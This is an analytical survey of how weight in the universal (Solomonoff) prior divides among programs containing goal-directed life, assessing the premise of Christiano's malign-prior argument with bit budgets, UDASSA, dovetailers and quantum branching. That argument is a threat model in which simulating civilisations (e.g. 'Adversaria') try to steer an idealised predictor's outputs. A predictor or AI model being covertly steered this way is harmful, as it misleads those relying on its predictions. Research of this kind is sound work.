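Let d be the length of the shortest dovetailer. Its value is the same whether the simplest living world takes 128 bits, as in Xu's budget, or the 16,000 that Hutter guessed for our own physics. If our physics is computable, the dovetailer's run includes human history, so a d-bit program contains evolved, goal-directed beings. Showing this doesn't require any replicators in the Game of Life. Nobody in this debate has worked out d, but a universal machine can already run programs, so the dovetailer mostly has to count through them and keep track of where it is. A few hundred bits seems more than enough on a simple machine.

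A commenter thought that powerful worlds need long laws, and a defender of Christiano's argument responded with the dovetailer, a short program that runs every program. The commenter complained about delay, saying that the inhabitants must do all the computing they need before the first place where they could usefully write a message.

The delay is enormous. With the schedule in the table, a 500-bit program doesn't start until the dovetailer has run for at least 5 × 10^300 steps. The universal prior ignores running time, so the delay doesn't affect whether the dovetailer contains life. But the commenter has a point about control, because the programs inside a dovetailer can't read or alter one another, and each civilisation has only the computing power available in its own world. So life could control most of one world inside the dovetailer, but never most of what the dovetailer computes.

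### What happens to the weight

Suppose a world has its own program of n bits, with a weight of 2^-n. Another program could run the dovetailer and pick out the same world from among the others. It needs d bits for the dovetailer and the world's number in the list. The n-bit programs have numbers from 2^n to 2^(n+1) - 1, so writing the number takes about n bits, plus a few to mark where it ends. The weight of this second route is about

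2^-(d + n) = 2^-d × 2^-n

If d is 200, the dovetailer adds about one part in 10^60 to the world's existing weight. It adds the same proportion to the weight of every lifeless world, so it doesn't make living worlds more likely relative to lifeless ones. Some numbers in the list, such as 10^100, have very short names, but "run program number 10^100" is then already a short program for that world without the dovetailer.

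The result is the same if we divide the dovetailers' weight without picking anything out. Let δ be the combined weight of all dovetailers as a share of the whole prior, L the living share of all other programs, and S the living share of everything. If each dovetailer divides its weight among its programs in the same proportions as the prior does, then

S = (1 - δ)L + δS

and therefore S = L. The dovetailers can be left out of the calculation.

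Another option is to credit the dovetailer's whole weight to every world inside it. Standish's appendix does this by defining a computation's measure as the sum of the weights of all programs that ever run it. Every computation then gets at least 2^-d. If d is 200, a world with a 300-bit program and one with a 16,000-bit program have almost exactly the same measure, and so do an orderly and an absurd future of the same person. Standish says the measure doesn't add up to a finite total, but that the ratio between the measures of one moment of experience and the next is well defined. If so, that ratio is close to 1 for almost any complicated continuation, which makes it useless for prediction. He also says the measure is the same for every universal machine, but the formula he gives to support this still contains program lengths, which depend on the machine.

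### Counting steps

Perhaps each world could get a share of the dovetailer's weight equal to its share of computing time, but that share depends on the schedule, even among schedules that run every program. If a schedule gives one step in a thousand to worlds with life, those worlds would get a thousandth of the weight.

- Equal turns is the schedule in the table, which gives each program one step per round.
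- The halving schedule from Schmidhuber's 1997 essay gives program 1 every second step, program 2 every second remaining step, and so on. Program k gets a share of 2^-k.
- FAST, the method behind Schmidhuber's speed prior, works in phases. In phase i it runs each program of n bits, up to n = i, for 2^(i-n) instructions. A 10-bit program gets 1,048,576 instructions in phase 30 and a 20-bit program gets 1,024.

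| Schedule | Long-run share of a 10-bit program | Long-run share of a 20-bit program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal turns | Falls towards 0 | Falls towards 0 | 1 |
| Halving | At most 2^-1,024 | At most 2^-1,048,576 | More than 10^315,000 |
| FAST | About 2^-10 | About 2^-20 | About 1,000 |

Only FAST agrees with the universal prior, although Schmidhuber designed it for speed. He notes that the halving schedule and FAST are equally fast up to a constant factor. That factor can be ignored when asking how soon a result appears, but here it determines each program's share of the computation.

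Giving every program equal turns doesn't produce a fixed answer, because each world's share of the steps depends on the order of the list. Someone could fill every second place with a program for the same world containing life, adding different unused code each time. The dovetailer would still run every program, but half of its steps would go to copies of that world.

Counting steps also penalises inefficient code. If one program takes a thousand steps to compute a tick of a world and another of the same length takes one, FAST runs the first for a thousandth as many ticks. Marchal would reject the whole method, since a world's inhabitants can't tell how many steps each tick takes or when it happens.

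Giving every observer equal weight fails for a different reason. Dai (1999), in *reasoning under computational limitations*, points out that there is no uniform distribution on an infinite set of separate possibilities. Equal probabilities for infinitely many observers would add up to either zero or infinity, not 1. A dovetailer that contains any evolved observers contains infinitely many, so any usable rule has to give some of them more weight than others.

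### Weighting observers by their descriptions

Wei Dai and the programmer Hal Finney proposed favouring observers who are easy to describe. Finney set out the view in *UD + ASSA* (Finney 2005), a July 2005 post to the Everything list, a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. People now call it UDASSA, for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". The universal distribution is the universal prior, and the assumption is that you should think of your present moment of experience as a random pick from all such moments, weighted by the prior.

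*Summary of UDASSA* suggests that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs with two parts. One part produces a universe and the other picks out the observer. If they take n and m bits, they contribute

2^-(n + m)

where m is the location cost. Copies count, because each copy gives programs another way to produce the same experience.

This rule treats the dovetailer the same way as the calculation above, because picking out a world adds the bits of that world's number to m. It also handles a program that only prints 1, 2, 3 and so on. That program eventually prints a number that encodes everything in your brain, but the instruction that picks out this number must be about as long as the number itself.

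Under this rule, if every place in a world takes the same number of bits to pick out, and beings with goals occupy a fraction f of the places, then the programs that pick out such beings have a combined weight of about f × 2^-n. Whether life spreads therefore matters a great deal to Christiano's premise. A world full of life keeps nearly all of its weight, while a world with one living planet in 10^30 loses as much weight as if its program were about 100 bits longer.

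UDASSA also provides evidence against the premise. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, predicts that no substantially simpler program can produce observers nearly as easily as our universe does. Suppose our laws take 16,000 bits and a 128-bit toy world produced observers nearly as easily. Its observers would outweigh us by a factor of about 10^4778, and we should be astonished to find ourselves here. Someone who accepts UDASSA should therefore doubt that such toy worlds exist, or that their inhabitants count as observers in the relevant sense. *Summary of UDASSA* leaves room for the second possibility by restricting the comparison to things with a similar nature and complexity to our own. The argument also depends on a guess about the length of our laws and on the contested step of treating yourself as a random pick.

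A philosopher who examined UDASSA at length was open to the universal prior but doubted that it solves puzzles about observers. He found it better than its rivals at handling infinitely many observers and cases where nobody knows how to count them. But he saw no good argument that the shortest programs split cleanly into one part that specifies a world and another that locates an observer in it. For example, a program might reuse the bits of its laws as a coordinate, so that specifying some arbitrary place would take almost no extra bits. UDASSA would then make you more likely to be whoever is there than someone else with the same experiences. Since all this also depends on an arbitrary choice of machine, he thought that people who claim to know what UDASSA implies are mostly guessing.

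These objections are strongest against claims about particular people. Which places have short descriptions matters less for the total weight of life in a world, as long as places with life don't have systematically shorter or longer descriptions than the rest. They might have shorter ones if civilisations deliberately occupied the places with short descriptions, as Christiano expects.

### Quantum branches

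A single short law can also contain many worlds, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in its own branch. Schmidhuber sees these branches as a by-product of running every program. On his account, they are different programs that give identical results for a while, so nothing really splits.

Finney thought quantum branching was a serious problem for UDASSA. The number of branches grows exponentially, so a program that picks out one observer has to specify the outcomes of an immense number of quantum events. The observer's weight would then be practically zero. He considered two solutions and liked neither. Perhaps most branches contain the same people, which seems bizarre. Or perhaps only one branch is real and a short program generates the apparent randomness, in which case human history was fixed before the Big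 Bang.

The problem is smaller for Christiano's premise, which doesn't depend on any particular person. As with random starting states, each branch has a tiny weight but there are correspondingly many branches, so life's share of the total weight is the fraction of branches that contain it.

How to measure that fraction is less clear. Suppose a measurement has a 90 per cent chance of one result and a 10 per cent chance of the other. Ten such measurements produce 1,024 branches. If all branches count equally, observers see the rare result five times on average. The Born rule, which physicists use to calculate quantum probabilities, gives an average of one, and experiments agree with the rule.

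A locator that uses one bit for every result gives all branches equal weight. A locator that uses an average of about 0.15 bits for the common result and 3.3 for the rare one, over many measurements, reproduces the Born rule. Schmidhuber's 1997 essay describes this kind of code as a way to compress our universe's history. Both locators are short, so description length alone isn't enough to choose between them. *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* tries to explain the Born rule by this kind of reasoning, apparently on the grounds that other rules would be less likely to produce conscious beings. An otherwise sympathetic commenter found that unsatisfying and wasn't confident that the argument works.

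### Inflating regions

Inflation is a proposed phase of extremely rapid expansion in the early universe. In some versions it always continues somewhere, and regions like ours keep dropping out of it forever. Garrett (2011) notes in *The Observer Class Hypothesis* that a typical observer is hard to define in such a universe.

To illustrate the difficulty with made-up numbers, suppose the number of regions doubles every billion years and life takes ten billion years to appear in each. At any given date, only one region in 1,024 is old enough to have life, however long the process has been going. But every region gets life if you follow it for long enough. So the share of regions with life is either one in 1,024 or all of them, and this ten-bit difference comes entirely from the order of counting, as with equal turns. Real inflation would double the number of regions vastly faster, so the gap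 would be far larger.

String theory raises the same issue for physical constants. Picking out a region that permits life may take far fewer bits than the 1,661 needed to pick out our own kind of region. If a short law produces all kinds of region in equal shares and one kind in 10^20 permits life, it takes only about 66 bits. But some kinds may form far more often than others.

### Is there a fact about how the weight divides?

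People on the Everything list disagreed from early on about whether there is an overall measure and, if so, what it is. A reply to Mazer (2001), in *Global measure and "one structure, one vote"*, lists four options: there is no overall measure, every distinct structure counts once, some more basic assumption leaves only one possible measure, or we have to work backwards from the computations inside a universe. The reply adds a fifth, that no overall measure exists but we can predict as if one did by using the universal prior, which matches any candidate up to a constant factor.

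Finney worried about that constant factor. If one universal machine makes heads more likely and another makes tails more likely, they can't both give the right probabilities for what we will see. He hoped that one machine would turn out to be the natural one but admitted that this was unlikely. Other people give up on there being a correct set of weights and treat the weights as a measure of how much they care about each observer. Dai, who has since rejected UDASSA, argued with Finney about whether choices could settle the question. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007), Finney considers a case with 91 people in one group and one in the other. He finds it compelling that each of them should believe they are in the larger group. But he suggests that they would ignore this probability when choosing and go by the outcomes they care about, so their choices wouldn't reveal it.

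Müller's theory applies the prior directly to an observer's present state rather than to a world, so the question of how to divide a world's weight does not arise.

The definition of the universal prior covers only programs and their outputs. On any given machine, the question of what a civilisation can write on the output tape has a definite answer, because the program has to contain the bits that pick out the sub-world, the place and the date. Assigning a share of a dovetailer's weight to the living things inside it, when none of them affects the output, requires a rule that the definition doesn't include.

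## What share of the prior such worlds could hold

If a universal dovetailer's weight divides among its programs as the rest of the prior does, dovetailers don't change the share that belongs to living worlds. That share then depends on ordinary programs. Estimates of it differ enormously, partly because people divide the weight of living worlds by three different totals:

- The total share divides it by the weight of all programs.
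- The rich share divides it by the weight of programs that do something complex.
- The record share counts only programs whose output matches some long record of observations.

Suppose living worlds have a combined weight of 2^-60 and programs that do something complex have a combined weight of 2^-40. Living worlds then hold about one part in 10^18 of the whole prior (the total share), but about one part in a million of the weight on complex programs (the rich share).

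Nobody in this debate claims that such worlds together hold a large share of the prior. On any ordinary machine, programs that stop at once or repeat themselves hold most of the weight. Even among the five-state Turing machines, about 97 per cent either halted or fell into a loop that a simple test could detect. If agents with goals take about 18 bits to emerge, as Christiano's critic estimated, the total share is at most about four in a million. The critic's range of 10 to 50 bits puts that limit between about one in a thousand and one in 10^15.

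### Christiano's estimate

Christiano's estimate is about the rich share. He guesses that worlds whose inhabitants try to shape the output hold more than a millionth (20 bits) or a billionth (30 bits) of the weight of programs that do "anything interesting", a share he calls absurdly high. If he is right, living worlds as a whole must hold at least as much, since they include these worlds.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses the same two numbers differently, as guesses at the chance that the inhabitants' own world has a short program on another civilisation's universal machine.

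Christiano's argument assumes that programs for living worlds need only a few tens of bits, which would limit the number of competitors. The weights of all programs add up to at most 1, so no more than about a billion separate programs can each have a weight of 2^-30 or more.

The word "interesting" also has no fixed meaning. The rich share is close to the total share if the word covers every program that escapes a simple loop test, and it is 1 by definition if the word covers only programs with agents. Christiano's figure makes most sense for something in between, such as programs whose worlds have lasting structures that move and interact, but he doesn't specify which programs count.

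The critic granted that the estimate might be right for living worlds in general. In their exchange, the critic split Christiano's whole story into five requirements and gave a best guess for each, for a total of 96 bits. Only the first 18 are for agents with goals to emerge. The other 78 are for what those agents would have to know and do to influence anyone outside their world, so most of this disagreement is not about whether such agents would emerge.

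The critic suspects that worlds which organise themselves into simple computations are at least as common as worlds which organise themselves into simple life. This fits the finding by Cotler and colleagues that some universal automata can't have replicators. If the critic is right, lifeless programs would make up a large share of the competing programs, but the rich share could still be nearly a half, which is far more than Christiano claims.

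### What a long record changes

Most of the other estimates concern the record share. Several come from posts listed in LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate about Christiano's argument. If x is the record, then

record share = (weight of living worlds whose programs print x) / M(x)

where M(x) is the weight of all programs whose output begins with x.

When the record consists of human observations, the premise is nearly trivial, because our world contains evolved beings with goals and a program that prints the record by simulating our world counts as a living world. The record share is therefore close to 1 unless some lifeless program, such as a very good compression scheme, is shorter than every program that simulates a world. The dispute is over how the weight divides between our world and simpler ones whose inhabitants might simulate ours.

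One LessWrong author guesses that specifying our physical laws takes a few hundred bits, while specifying our experiences directly takes more than 10,000. The extra bits specify our location in space and time, a way of reading out what we observe, and the outcomes of quantum events that led to us. A 300-bit program that printed the same record of our experiences would get about 10^2920 times the prior weight of a 10,000-bit one. But 300 bits would cover only the simpler world itself. The program also has to determine which of the many possible records to print, and any bits this takes reduce the difference in length.

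A second LessWrong author made the comparison in more detail. Someone who lives for 80 years and receives 10^7 bits a second from the senses accumulates more than 10^16 bits. Simulating the Earth alone would not help, because writing out the state of its roughly 10^51 electrons would take around 10^51 bits. A program that simulates the whole universe is much shorter because, as Xu argues, the universe had a simpler beginning. That program needs a few hundred bits for the laws, between a few thousand and 10^8 bits to describe the kind of observer, and a code that picks out one observer of that kind. With quantum branching, that code could easily take 10^8 bits or more.

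This author expects the laws of our universe and those of a rival world to be about equally long, so the length of the laws doesn't decide the matter. Hutter's and Xu's figures differ by nearly 16,000 bits, which suggests otherwise, but that gap is less than 0.02% of a code of 10^8 bits. The author first thought that complicated worlds outnumber simple ones by too much for the simple ones to matter much, but changed position after doing the estimate.

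A commenter elsewhere suggested that simulated copies of us would outweigh the original if there is a world whose physics is about 20 bits simpler than ours, where intelligent beings control at least a millionth of the matter or space and use at least a millionth of that to simulate us. Saving 20 bits multiplies the weight by about a million, which offsets only one of the two fractions, so at those minimum values the simulations are still 20 bits short. But humans occupy far less than a trillionth of our own universe, so picking us out there takes more than 40 bits. If the simulators run only the places where people live, the simulated copies therefore outweigh the original. The commenter was unsure which way the comparison goes.

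Wyeth expects the two routes to take a similar number of bits. Intelligent life fills Adversaria, so a program that contains its laws can define intelligence in a few more bits and use that definition to find observers in Predictoria. Singling out an observer there should therefore never take many more bits than Adversaria's laws do. He sees no drastic advantage for Adversaria at the start, and in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* he expects its weight to fall as people make more observations without any sign of interference.

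### A budget for one world

This budget combines the earlier figures for a program with evolved, goal-directed life. Each entry is the number of bits needed given the entries above it. The bits can be added because the weights multiply. The middle values total 468 bits, and the last two columns show the total when a single entry is replaced with its low or high value.

| Entry | Low | Middle | High | Total if only this entry is low | Total if only this entry is high |
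|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 32 | 375 | 16,000 | 125 | 16,093 |
| Starting state | 8 | 64 | 300,000 | 412 | 300,404 |
| Location in time | 0 | 9 | 175 | 459 | 634 |
| Chance that life arises and takes control | 0 | 20 | 100 | 448 | 548 |
| Total | 40 | 468 | 316,275 | | |

This table is only an illustration. Some entries are guesses, others come from worlds where nobody has seen evolution produce intelligence, and the three columns draw on different worlds.

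The low value for the rule is Xu's 4 bytes for the Game of Life in the tersest language. The middle value is halfway between the 250 and 500 bits estimated for a soup of random programs. The high value is Hutter's guess for the shortest program for known physics. The low value for the starting state is one byte, for an instruction that fills the grid from the random tape. The middle value is Xu's pattern in an 8 by 8 box, and the high value is the linear propagator written out glider by glider.

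The first value for the location in time applies if the question is only whether life appears, the second if life lasts as long as it took to arise, and the third if life appears around tick 10^100 and lasts for 10^50 ticks. The three values for the last entry assume that life arises and takes control in nearly every such program, in one in a million, and in one in 10^30.

The totals give weights of about one in 10^12, one in 10^141 and one in 10^95,208. The rule and the starting state account for nearly all of this spread. The date and the chance of life matter much less, provided that chance is above zero. If no starting state leads to life under a given rule, extra bits can't produce life under that rule.

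On an infinite random grid, a given rule leads to life controlling most of the grid from almost every starting grid or from almost none. Each cell's starting state is an independent coin toss, so by a standard result in probability theory, any property of the whole grid that stays the same when the grid shifts sideways has probability 0 or 1. Life ending up in control of most of the grid is such a property. Odds such as one in a million apply to a choice among rules, small seeds or finite grids.

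No real world would need all the bits in the high column. Our own world seems to have a simple starting state, so if known physics is computable, the shortest program for a world with life needs at most a little more than Hutter's 16,000 bits, not counting the bits to locate anyone in it. A world that needs a 300,000-bit replicator in its starting state would add almost nothing to the total prior weight.

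The budget covers a single program. If there are many living worlds, it underestimates their combined weight by an unknown amount.

The rich share depends more on the difference in length between the laws of living worlds and those of lifeless worlds with complex behaviour than on either length alone. If the lengths are equal, the 375 bits for the rule cancel out, and so does an instruction that fills the grid at random. Only the 20 bits for the chance of life remain, which gives a rich share of one in a million. That agrees with Christiano only because the middle value assumes it. If the lifeless worlds need just 60 bits for their laws, the rich share falls by another 315 bits, a factor of about 10^95.

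### Why nobody can compute the share

Each program shown to contain evolved, goal-directed life raises the known minimum for the total weight of such programs. In principle, someone with a reliable test for such life could run all programs in turn, add up the weights of those that pass and get ever closer to the true total. But they would never know how close they were, because a program that has shown no life so far might still produce some.

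A program could check whether each even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, and start simulating a world with life at the first exception. It would contain life only if Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is false. Any other open-ended search could be set up to start such a world in the same way, so deciding which programs contain life is at least as hard as deciding which programs halt.

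Proofs that particular programs are lifeless lower the upper bound on the total share. Suppose someone has found one 468-bit program that contains life and has proved that programs making up 99.9 per cent of the prior are lifeless. The total share then lies between about one in 10^141 and one in a thousand. To fix it to within a factor of two, they would have to determine which programs contain life across all but about one part in 10^141 of the prior. Researchers have not yet determined even whether every six-state Turing machine halts.

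A finite census must also stop at some length. If it covers every program of up to 40 bits, it will miss a 50-bit prefix that starts a living world whatever bits follow. Such a prefix holds 2^-50 of the prior. Two universal machines could agree on every program in the census and still give living worlds very different shares of the prior weight outside it.

The share also depends on the choice of machine. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) mentions a common reply, that priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate. This helps with predicting the next observation, but not with the total share or the rich share, which are about the weights before there are any data.

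Even if predictions converge, they don't determine the weights of the worlds behind them. Suppose a prior gives a weight of 1/2 to world A, 1/4 to world B and 1/4 to a program that chooses between A and B with a fair coin. The same prior can be described as giving 5/8 to A and 3/8 to B, with identical predictions. The universal prior includes many programs that choose among others in this way, so its predictions are compatible with many ways of dividing the weight among worlds. Counting random tapes on one chosen machine removes some of this freedom, but the weights again depend on the choice of machine and on how dovetailers are counted.
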